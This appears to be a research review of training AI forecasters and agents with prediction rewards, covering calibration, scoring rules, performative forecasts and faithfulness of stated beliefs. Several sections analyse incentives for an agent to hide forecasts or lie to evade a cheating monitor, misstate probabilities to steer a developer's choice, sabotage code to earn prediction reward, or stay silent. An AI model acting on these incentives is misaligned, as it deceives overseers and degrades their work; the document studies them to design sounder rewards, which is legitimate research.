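Over many such events, the 70% forecaster gets the better total score if more than 65% of them happen. Out of 100 events, 70 should happen on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so the worse forecaster still wins about one time in seven. Reducing that to one in 20 takes roughly 250 events, and more if the events are related, as when several questions concern the same election.

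Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over thousands of events, but test sets are often small. *Future-as-Label* measures calibration with ten bins on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a calibration error of about 0.05 on so few questions.

### Why GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a group contains only two forecasts, 70% and 90%, and the true chance is again 70%. The 90% forecast scores better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. On average it scores worse by 0.04, as it should.

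But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however far apart their scores are. The 90% forecast then gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, for an average of +0.4, so training favours the overconfident forecast. Larger groups weaken this effect but don't remove it. When most forecasts in a group are high, their scores are close together if the event happens and further apart if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This imbalance grows as the forecasts become more confident.

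Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this effect with two experiments. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category and received the logarithmic score as its reward. With standard GRPO, it ended up predicting 1% for every category whose true rate was below one half and 99% for every category whose true rate was above it. The second used results from real laboratory tests, and a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell.

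| Training method | Calibration error, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |

Leaving out the division fixes the problem. Accuracy hardly changes, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would miss it. The gene result may overstate the problem a careful developer would see, because Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested the standard model late in training, after its validation reward had begun to fall.

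The same thing happens with real events. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues extend the theory to questions with several possible outcomes. If outcome k has a true probability q_k, and the model's scores have a standard deviation of σ_k when k occurs, then in large groups training pushes the forecast towards probabilities proportional to

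q_k / (σ_k + ε)

For example, suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and scores vary half as much when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does. The target then becomes about 67%, 20% and 13%. Other patterns of variation could make forecasts too cautious, but in the experiments the forecasts became too extreme.

### What the training achieves

These three experiments all use yes-or-no questions and leave out the division. Lower is better for both measures. The test sets differ, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

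| Experiment | Model size | Training questions | Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion | About 100,000 | Brier | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | Logarithmic | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 120 billion | 7,076 | Brier | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

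The gains in the last row are larger than they look. Of those test events, 28.5% happened, so always answering 28.5% would score 0.204, and training more than doubled the model's lead over that rule. The 2025 model did worse than people's forecasts, as reflected in Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151 on the same questions.

Forecasting companies report similar gains. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. Its score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, which put it slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Without Mantic's research system and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points.

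For open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues first tried RLCR's reward, correctness minus the Brier score. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They then added another point for a right answer, which raises the average reward for a guess with a 10% chance of being right from 0.01 to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on 302 later questions.

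In all these experiments, the model reads articles that another system has found. Ye and colleagues instead train a 106-billion-parameter agent to search for its own evidence. They used 1,028 events and had the agent forecast most of them on several dates, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score, which here adds up the errors for all possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. With one date per event, the Brier score fell only to 0.668. The extra dates give the agent more varied evidence to learn from, but all forecasts of an event are graded against the same outcome, so chance in that outcome affects them all.

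To test whether the agent had become better at research or at judging probabilities, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it had collected before and after training and gave them to several models. The articles from after training improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. With no articles, it still won by 0.035, and the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have got by giving every outcome an equal chance. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making fewer overconfident guesses.

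In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also train a search agent, using just over 2,100 Polymarket questions. Calibration improved by 30–40%, while searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. They interpret the drop as better discipline, though it could also mean less thorough research. They also report that the agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against its 0.256, but the difference is far too small to show which is better.

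### What happens to the reasoning

These rewards mostly do not grade the reasoning, but training with them still changes it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, models trained with the Brier and logarithmic rewards had nearly identical Brier scores, but their responses averaged 1,089 tokens with the Brier reward and 454 with the logarithmic one. Training with a third reward, which concentrates on forecasts near 50%, led to responses averaging 2,692 tokens and the worst forecasts of the five rewards tested. The main comparison has one run per reward, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

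The reasoning can also become incoherent. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, some of their model's reasoning switched between English and Chinese or turned into fragments. Their penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning became incoherent and then disappeared, though the model still received its reward for correct formatting. Models first trained to imitate examples of reasoning stayed coherent under the same training method, but their reasoning shrank under another method.

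*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether a trained forecaster's arguments matter. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter forecaster trained with reinforcement learning. This moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs. Some of the shifts may be noise, since each forecast was an average of only three runs. The researchers also compared the reasoning by word overlap, which is a crude measure of whether an argument has changed.

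They also made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67% of the questions it gave the same answer as it did with reasoning, with nearly the same confidence, and reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. If the forecast depends so little on the written argument, rewarding the forecast may do little to improve the argument. But without the same tests on the models before training, we can't tell from these results whether training strengthened or weakened the connection between argument and forecast.

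In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for errors, such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability, in 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 Polymarket questions. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result is consistent with the worry that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of an argument.

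They instead have a judge model score the agent's searches, evidence and reasoning without knowing the outcome. A fabricated fact or similarly serious error earns −1, and everything else earns between 0 and 1. In a 35-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples, this reward lowered the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training method and to 0.176 with another. Reasoning that the judge rated higher was therefore associated with better forecasts, but the main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes.

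*WorldReasoner* (2026) checks a forecaster's reasoning more closely against real events. For each question, it records the developments that turned out to matter, then measures how many of them the forecaster had included in its reasoning. The method is meant for evaluation, but a similar score could serve as a training reward.

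## Vague, withheld and self-fulfilling predictions

In most forecasting experiments, the forecaster answers questions written by someone else. An agent that writes its own predictions decides what to predict, how precisely, and whether to predict at all, and its actions then help determine whether those predictions come true. It can therefore score well without providing much information.

### Vague predictions

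Suppose the coding agent writes "the output will change" before it reruns test_parse. Almost any edit makes this true, so a grader that only checks whether the prediction came true will nearly always reward it. "The test will fail with an IndexError" is far more informative but wrong more often, so it receives less reward, and training with this grader favours the vaguer claim.

The judge model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* gave full marks to a prediction nearly as vague as this. In a related case, VAGEN's judge accepted stock sentences. But few studies seem to have measured how much vaguer predictions become during training.

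A fixed set of questions that a program can check, as in Wang's experiments, leaves less room for vague wording, but predictions about anything else go unrewarded. Wang also logged how well the agents predicted which objects they would see, but didn't count this towards the reward, so an agent got no extra reward for expecting a knife rather than just "some objects". Fixed questions also don't stop an agent from seeking out situations where the answers are obvious, as Wang's dark room shows.

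Another option is to reward detail. The F1 score in VAGEN does this because it falls when the agent leaves out true facts. But it also rewards guessing. Suppose a scene has three true facts, and the agent is sure of two and only 50% sure of its guess at the third. Stating only the two gives an F1 of 0.8. Adding the guess gives 1 if it is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.83, so the agent scores higher on average by stating its guess as fact.

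Grading that demands detail shouldn't penalize a model for missing details it couldn't have predicted. The judge in *Qwen-AgentWorld* has separate instructions for each kind of environment, which sort content into types so that it doesn't mark predictions down over things like timestamps and process IDs. Someone has to write these exemptions, and a model can be vague about anything they cover without being penalized.

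A more general approach is to pay for information, meaning how much the forecast improves on what an uninformed observer would have guessed. Let b be the base rate of the event and f the agent's stated probability. The reward, in bits, is

log₂(f / b) if the event happens

log₂((1 − f) / (1 − b)) if it doesn't

Here are some invented examples, assuming that the agent's probabilities are accurate:

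| Prediction | Base rate | Agent's probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The output will change" | 98% | 99% | 0.005 bits |
| "test_parse will pass" | 50% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| "test_parse will fail with an IndexError" | 5% | 60% | 1.65 bits |

A grader that only checks whether the claim came true would rank these in the opposite order. The difficulty is finding the base rates. For test results, they can come from logs of earlier runs, but free text has no obvious equivalent. Informative predictions also aren't always useful, so an agent could score highly by predicting the exact wording of a startup message.

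### Honest uncertainty and evasion

A forecast of 50% may be evasive, or it may be the best anyone can do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score into two parts that help to separate these cases. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

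The p(1 − p) term comes from the randomness of the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. The (p − f)² term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If a flaky test passes half the time, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on average, and no other forecast does better. If the test passes 90% of the time and the agent knows this, a forecast of 50% still scores 0.25 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.09. A proper scoring rule therefore discourages hedging, although the score alone isn't enough to identify which forecasts are hedges.

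Running the test several times can reveal more. Boeken and colleagues give an estimate of (p − f)² that is right on average. If a fraction p̂ of n runs pass, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

After a forecast of 50%, ten runs with five passes give −0.03 (effectively zero), while ten runs with nine passes give 0.15. This requires ten runs instead of one.

Repeated runs account for the environment's randomness but not for the agent's ignorance. Most tests always give the same result for a given patch, and the agent is unsure because it hasn't read all the code. If all ten runs pass, an agent that wrote 50% because it couldn't tell and one that wrote 50% despite knowing the answer both get 0.25. To separate them, the grader has to know what probability the agent's evidence supported. The cups simulator used by Sin and colleagues can calculate this exactly, but nothing comparable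 exists for a large codebase.

### Withheld predictions

Now suppose that forecasts are optional and that the reward for each one is minus its Brier score. An honest 80% forecast earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, so it averages

0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × (−0.64) = −0.16

The agent gets 0 reward for making no prediction, but loses reward on average for any honest forecast that is less than certain. Its best strategy is therefore to make no prediction unless it is sure.

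The solution is to pay for improvement over a baseline forecast, b. With z as the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the reward is

(b − z)² − (f − z)²

Both terms contain the same unavoidable p(1 − p), which cancels and leaves an expected reward of

(p − b)² − (p − f)²

The best forecast is still f = p, which earns (p − b)² on average, or 0.09 when p = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Because an honest forecast never loses on average, staying silent is never better than forecasting honestly. Prediction markets use the same idea. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes markets in which each trader earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one.

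The reward depends heavily on the baseline b. If b is 0.5 for every question, the reward is 0.25 minus the Brier score, and "the output will change" at 99% gets 0.24, more than the useful forecast about test_parse. If b is instead each question's base rate from the table, the three predictions get 0.0001, 0.09 and 0.30.

The baseline also has to be outside the agent's control. If it is the agent's own earlier forecast, the agent can start with a bad forecast and earn reward by correcting it. Chen and colleagues note a similar trick in markets, where a trader may mislead others to profit from the correction later. Wang's reward for improving on the previous turn has this weakness in principle.

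Even with a good baseline, an overconfident agent can lose. If it writes 73% for patches that pass 35% of the time, roughly the averages that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents, it earns

(0.35 − 0.5)² − (0.35 − 0.73)² = −0.12

Training might then teach the agent to stay silent, much as the search agents that Xuan and colleagues trained seem to have learned to give up. A small penalty for silence would help. An agent with nothing to add could avoid it by writing b, which always scores exactly 0.

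### What the agent can still leave out

The baseline reward is largest where the agent knows much more than the baseline, but an overseer may care about other predictions. For example, an agent could forecast the results of ten routine checks and make no prediction about whether its change will break the login page.

Chen and colleagues give the analogy of a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions are likely to count, they neglect the others. The assistant therefore has to give every question some chance of being graded and divide the graded question's score by that chance. Similarly, a training program could draw questions at random from a long list and ask the agent to answer them before it acts. If a question comes up one time in five, its score is multiplied by five. This method makes the rewards noisier and covers only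 the questions someone thought to put on the list.

The agent may also have a reason to hide a particular expectation. Suppose it has hard-coded a test's expected output and thinks the patch has only a 30% chance of passing a hidden test. With b = 0.5, stating this forecast earns 0.04. If a monitor reads the forecasts and penalises signs of cheating by more than that, the agent gets more reward by leaving this one out. It could put the expectation in its free reasoning, which the prediction reward doesn't cover, or not write it down.

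Asking the model directly about the hidden test makes it lose more by evading. A false forecast of 80% scores 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21 on average, 0.25 less than the honest forecast. But if the monitor's penalty is larger than 0.25, the model still does better by lying.

Few experiments, if any, seem to measure such omissions under a prediction reward. The closest evidence concerns answers, such as the "Unknown" replies that Chandak and colleagues saw and the deliberate errors that Tan and colleagues found. Neither result shows whether an agent would selectively hide forecasts. Researchers could test this directly by making the forecast field optional in some training runs and compulsory in others, then comparing which predictions go missing.

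### When a forecast steers a decision

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't affect the event. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. An agent violates it whenever its forecast influences what someone does next.

Suppose the agent drafts two patches, one with a 50% chance of working and one with a 25% chance, and a developer will apply whichever has the higher stated chance. If the agent is honest, the developer applies the better patch and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it says 20% for the better patch, the developer applies the worse one, and the agent's accurate forecast of 25% gets an expected score of 0.19. Lower is better, so the lie pays, and no one ever tests the 20%. (The numbers come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who analysed this problem in 2010.)

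Scoring predictions by how much they improve on a baseline doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company must choose between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert tells the truth about solar but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

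A baseline can reward sabotage when the agent making the predictions also takes the actions. If patches like this one usually pass 90% of the time, an agent that makes sure its patch passes can earn at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for predicting it. An agent that deliberately breaks the code and predicts a failure earns 0.81. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for passing is enough to make the working patch more rewarding, but many intermediate results have no outcome reward.

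Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker picks an action by a fixed rule, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action the only best strategy. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends their work to random choices and more than two outcomes, and describes every scoring rule that makes honesty a best strategy.

One solution is to choose the action at random, giving every action some chance, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the developer applies the favoured patch 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, a score on the second patch is multiplied by ten. The expected total is the sum of the scores for both patches, whichever one the developer favours, so steering the choice gains nothing. However, the developer must sometimes apply the worse patch. Reducing its probability to one in a thousand makes that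 rarer, but multiplies its score by a thousand when it is applied. In a sandbox, a training program could avoid the problem by running both patches from copies of the same starting point, which isn't possible on a live website.

The alternative is to reward good results as well as accuracy. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, an action with a stated chance q of success earns 2q − q² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails. A forecaster who honestly states a chance p expects a reward of p², which is 0.25 for the better patch and 0.06 for the worse one. The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues is the same, so it also removes the incentive to steer the developer towards the worse patch. This only works if the developer wants what the reward counts as success, and the reward doesn't penalize a lie about the patch not chosen if the lie doesn't change the choice.

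Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for any measure that rates outcomes from 0 to 1. If the expected values of any two actions always differ by more than some known amount Δ, adding a proper score with a maximum of Δ rewards accuracy without changing the best action. This supports the common practice of adding a small prediction reward to an outcome reward. However, two actions are often nearly equally good, so Δ may have to be tiny. Wang also found that when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the prediction reward's small weight.

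These solutions can fail when combined. Chen and Kash describe a randomised scheme that works when the expert receives the full score but fails when the expert is rewarded only for improving on the current forecast. In the second case, if the current forecasts for two actions are 80% and 70%, an expert who agrees with both does best by changing each to 75%.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using competing forecasters instead. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, and the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster says 20% for the better patch and the other honestly says 50%. The developer still applies that patch, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is (0.5 − 0.5)² − (0.5 − 0.2)² = −0.09. Steering the developer towards a patch whose outcome is easier to predict doesn't help a forecaster, because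 the prediction becomes easier for both of them.

The main proof makes the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In Hudson's toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision. The training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than just taking away the incentive did. RWML's training has a similar structure. Its eight competing predictions all concern the same observation, so an easy observation gives none of them an advantage.

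### When a forecast changes its own outcome

A forecast can also affect an event directly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Customers read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability q, the actual probability becomes

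q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run makes that the actual chance. Oesterheld and colleagues call these forecasts fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so 10% and 90% score equally well even though the bank is probably safe in one case and probably doomed in the other. But the best expected score, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which raises the actual probability to 94.6%.

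Milder influence also distorts forecasts. Suppose 70% is the only fixed point, and every 10 points added to the forecast raises the actual chance by 2.5 points. The best-scoring forecast is then 80%, which makes the actual chance 72.5%. Its expected Brier score is 0.205, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast of 70% (lower is better). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In this example the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the gap between 80% and 72.5%. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found that errors of more than 5–10% were common.

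For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit, but it rewards accuracy very unevenly. If the actual chance can move by up to half as much as the forecast, keeping the error below about 0.7 percentage points with the rule in the paper makes accuracy near 67% roughly 360 times as important as accuracy near 50%. A model trained this way might forecast badly around 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation, but assumes the user can also carry out audits.

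Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose restrictions, which prevent the cases. A forecast of few cases leads to no restrictions, and cases rise. They suggest forecasting separately what will happen with and without restrictions. Both forecasts can be correct if announcing them affects cases only through the government's decision. But that decision still depends on the forecasts, so the forecaster can again gain by steering it. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule that gives higher scores for easily predicted events can guarantee honesty for every way of turning forecasts into decisions. Their estimate of (p − f)² from repeated outcomes avoids this problem because it doesn't reward making the event more predictable.

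The training method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster can reach a fixed point if each update treats the latest outcome probabilities as given and ignores the forecast's effect on them. In the 70% example, a forecast of 80% leads to an actual chance of 72.5%. That becomes the next forecast, which leads to 70.6%, and the sequence approaches 70%. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60% end at 10%, and forecasts that start above 60% end at 90%. Both final forecasts match the probabilities they produce, but the bank's fate depends on the starting forecast.

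Supervised training on recorded results, like the forecast loss that Ge and colleagues use, works in roughly this way. A prediction reward doesn't, because reinforcement learning favours whatever raised the score, including any effect the forecast had on the event. A forecast can have such an effect even if no person reads it, because the model writes its next command with the forecast in its context. Supervised training isn't a complete safeguard, though. Hudson points out that a model might still learn to choose between possible predictions by their expected scores, or might start doing so once it is in a setting where its predictions have effects.

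## Whether a model acts on the predictions it states

A prediction reward can make a model's stated predictions more accurate without changing what the model does. Suppose the coding agent has learned to forecast test results well, writes "test_parse will fail, 90%" in its forecast field, and then submits the patch anyway. The test fails, so the agent receives nearly the full prediction reward, but it submitted for a reason unrelated to the forecast, such as a habit of submitting after ten steps. An overseer who read the forecast and expected the agent to keep working on the patch would have been wrong.

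A model's actions can agree with its forecasts even if it doesn't rely on them. An agent that forecasts a pass and then submits may have relied on the forecast, or it may have been going to submit anyway and written a forecast to fit. Wrong forecasts are more informative, because an agent that relies on one should make the corresponding mistake. Researchers can create such cases by editing the forecast. They can also test whether the forecast helps an observer predict the agent's behaviour in changed circumstances, or compare it with what the model's internal activations encode.

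### Judging a belief by the truth or by the evidence

The most detailed evidence comes from the cups task of Sin and colleagues, whose method is RLVB (reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs). In one scene, the agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty, so the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The table scores four possible next turns.

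| Belief line | Action | Line scored by the truth | Outcome reward | Action scored by the evidence | Line scored by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible: cups 2, 4" | Lift cup 2 | 0.5 | Comes later | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| "Possible: all" | Lift cup 2 | 0.25 | Comes later | 0.00 | −2.64 |
| "Possible: cups 2, 4" | Answer cup 4 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | −7.42 | −0.07 |
| "Possible: cup 4" | Answer cup 4 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | −7.42 | −9.92 |

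A grader that knows the hidden answer gives "Possible: cups 2, 4" a score of 0.5, because one of the two cups is right. It gives "Possible: cup 4" a score of 1 if the cylinder is there and 0 if it isn't. In half of such scenes, an unsupported guess therefore scores higher than a correct statement of what the agent knows. Both lines average 0.5 over many scenes, so training on this score doesn't favour the honest one.

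A proper scoring rule partly fixes this. With the Brier score, where lower is better, giving cup 4 a 50% chance always scores 0.25, while giving it 100% scores 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. The honest forecast scores better on average, but the guess still scores better in half the scenes. Scoring against the evidence ranks the turns correctly every time, because the score doesn't depend on where the cylinder is.

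To score actions against the evidence, the simulator lists every hidden arrangement that fits what the agent has seen and computes how likely each answer is. A planning algorithm then assigns a value to each possible action. Answering now would be right half the time, so its value is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 would reveal the answer but take one more step, so its value is just under 0. The algorithm converts these values into the probability that a near-ideal player would choose each action, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The reward is about 0 for lifting either remaining cup and −7.42 for answering cup 4, even if the cylinder is there.

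Training compares several turns from the same point in a game, much as GRPO compares whole attempts. An unnecessary extra step lowers the reward by only about 0.2, so the agent mainly learns not to answer too soon. The main version of RLVB uses only this reward for the action and does not score the belief line, though the training update can still change that line.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead judge beliefs by whether they are true. Their system plays text adventure games with two language models. One keeps a list of claims about the game, each with one of seven certainty words from "confirmed" to "unknown", and the other chooses the actions. A judge model compares each claim with the game's true state. A true claim scores 1 if its certainty word is suitable and 0.5 if it isn't, and a false claim scores 0. Sin and colleagues object that when two answers are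 equally likely, this judge rewards a claim that names only the true one. The half credit should discourage overstatement, but the true state alone doesn't show which certainty word the evidence supported.

The belief model also gets reward for using its certainty words equally often, which gives it a reason to hedge even when it has seen everything it needs.

Singh and colleagues report that the beliefs become better calibrated during a game, with the Brier score falling from 0.40 to 0.28. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better, although they describe their result as better than chance. Their calculation probably makes the beliefs look worse than they are, because it treats "unknown" as a 0% chance when more than half of the claims with that label turned out to be true. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true.

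Sin and colleagues also trained agents with a judge that checks stated beliefs against the newest observation and the true state. These agents gave 56% to 83% of their answers before they had enough evidence, compared with 44% to 46% for agents trained with RLVB. The RLVB agents were also more accurate in eight of nine comparisons. However, the judge scored beliefs while RLVB scored actions, and the two methods sampled games differently, so the results don't cleanly compare grading against the truth with grading against the evidence.

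### Do the trained agents follow their own belief lines?

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both the untrained and trained agents wrote a belief line before each action. The table shows how often agents answered, before and after training, when the evidence was insufficient and their belief line still named several answers. Evidence counted as sufficient once it gave one answer a probability of at least 95%.

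| Tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups and two other tabletop games | 7.9% → 0.1% | 67.9% → 0.6% | 29.2% → 0.1% |
| Finding a key's room, and MineSweeper | 15.7% → 0.1% | 28.9% → 1.3% | 21.3% → 0.1% |
| Pictures seen through a small window | 3.2% → 0.9% | 8.5% → 2.0% | 7.5% → 2.2% |

The untrained models therefore answered on 3% to 68% of these turns and the trained ones on 0.1% to 2.2%. The last row slightly understates the change, because nearly all of the trained agents' early answers with an open belief line in that row came after they had used all 35 moves and could only answer. The window puzzles never appeared in training, so the change carried over to new tasks.

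The stated beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. On the window puzzles, the share of turns on which the line listed exactly the answers still possible fell by 5 to 8 percentage points for all three models. On the games used in training, this share fell for two models. It rose from 48% to 60% for the third, mainly because that model wrote fewer unreadable lines.

These averages don't show one improvement. Trained agents play for longer and reach harder situations, so Sin and colleagues also compared the agents in situations that both had reached while several answers were still possible. The trained agents less often named a single answer too early. For Qwen3-VL-4B on the tabletop games, the rate of early answers fell from 28.5% to 4.7%. The belief line had become more cautious, even though the reward was not computed from it. Sin and colleagues estimate that this greater caution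 explains 17% to 47% of the drop in early answers on the tabletop games, and that the rest comes from acting on the line.

The tabletop results count against the idea that the trained agents had simply become reluctant to answer at all. While the evidence was insufficient, they almost never answered if their line named several answers, but answered on about 79% of turns if it named one. For single-answer lines, the rate was the same once the evidence was sufficient. General reluctance is a more plausible explanation in the key-finding game and MineSweeper, where trained agents answered on only 7% to 33% of the turns on which their line named a single answer and the evidence was still insufficient. An extra step reduces the reward so little that an agent has little incentive not to look again after its line names a single answer.

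The agents' mistakes are further evidence that they act on what they write. Sometimes the line still listed several possibilities after the evidence had settled the answer. In the tabletop games, trained agents followed the line and kept looking on 63% to 75% of these turns, compared with 6% to 47% for untrained agents. The trained agents answered on the rest, so the line wasn't the only influence on what they did. In one game, a trained agent looking for an orange cylinder lifted cups 1, 2 and 3 and wrote the correct remaining possibilities after each one. It then lifted cup 4, mistook the orange cylinder there for a yellow one, wrote "Possible: 5" and acted on that wrong belief by answering cup 5.

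Training raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across three benchmarks, entirely because the agents waited for more evidence before answering. When they answered with the same amount of evidence as untrained agents, they were no more accurate. On the training games they were less accurate, because they faithfully followed their misreadings.

None of this shows that the written line causes the action. The agent reasons before it writes the line, and a misreading in that reasoning could produce both the wrong line and the wrong answer.

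### What changed when the reward read the belief

Sin and colleagues also tested a variant that adds a score for the belief line. The score penalises lines that omit answers the evidence allows or include answers the evidence has ruled out. It also checks whether the action the line implies would be a good one. The first two rows below compare Qwen3-VL-4B with and without this score, using the same amount of training data. The third row shows the result of rewarding only the line, and the last shows the untrained model.

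| Reward | Accuracy, training games | Accuracy, window puzzles | Accuracy, robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Action and belief line | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Belief line only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Untrained, with a belief line | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |

Rewarding the line raised the share of exact lines from 39% to 57% on the training games and from 60% to 82% on the window puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and on the robot tasks it fell by almost ten points. The larger of the other two models also wrote more exact lines with the belief score, but Qwen3.5-4B did not, and neither became more accurate.

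One reason may be that the agent began to act on single-answer lines almost automatically. When the line named one answer, the agent answered 98% of the time if the evidence supported that answer and 95% of the time if the evidence still allowed several. Without the belief score, these figures were 83% and 44%. The variant was more faithful in the sense that it acted on what it wrote more often, but this made it commit to premature conclusions more often.

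The third row gives the clearest reason to be cautious about prediction rewards in general. Rewarding only the belief line left accuracy unchanged on the games used in training, reduced it elsewhere, and did not teach the agent when to stop looking.

### Editing a prediction to see whether the action changes

Changing the line that states a prediction is a direct way to test whether it matters. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. In another, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the model probably isn't using it.

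Written reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model may rely on written reasoning mainly when it can't solve the problem without it. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied on their reasoning less on most of the tasks. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still useful.

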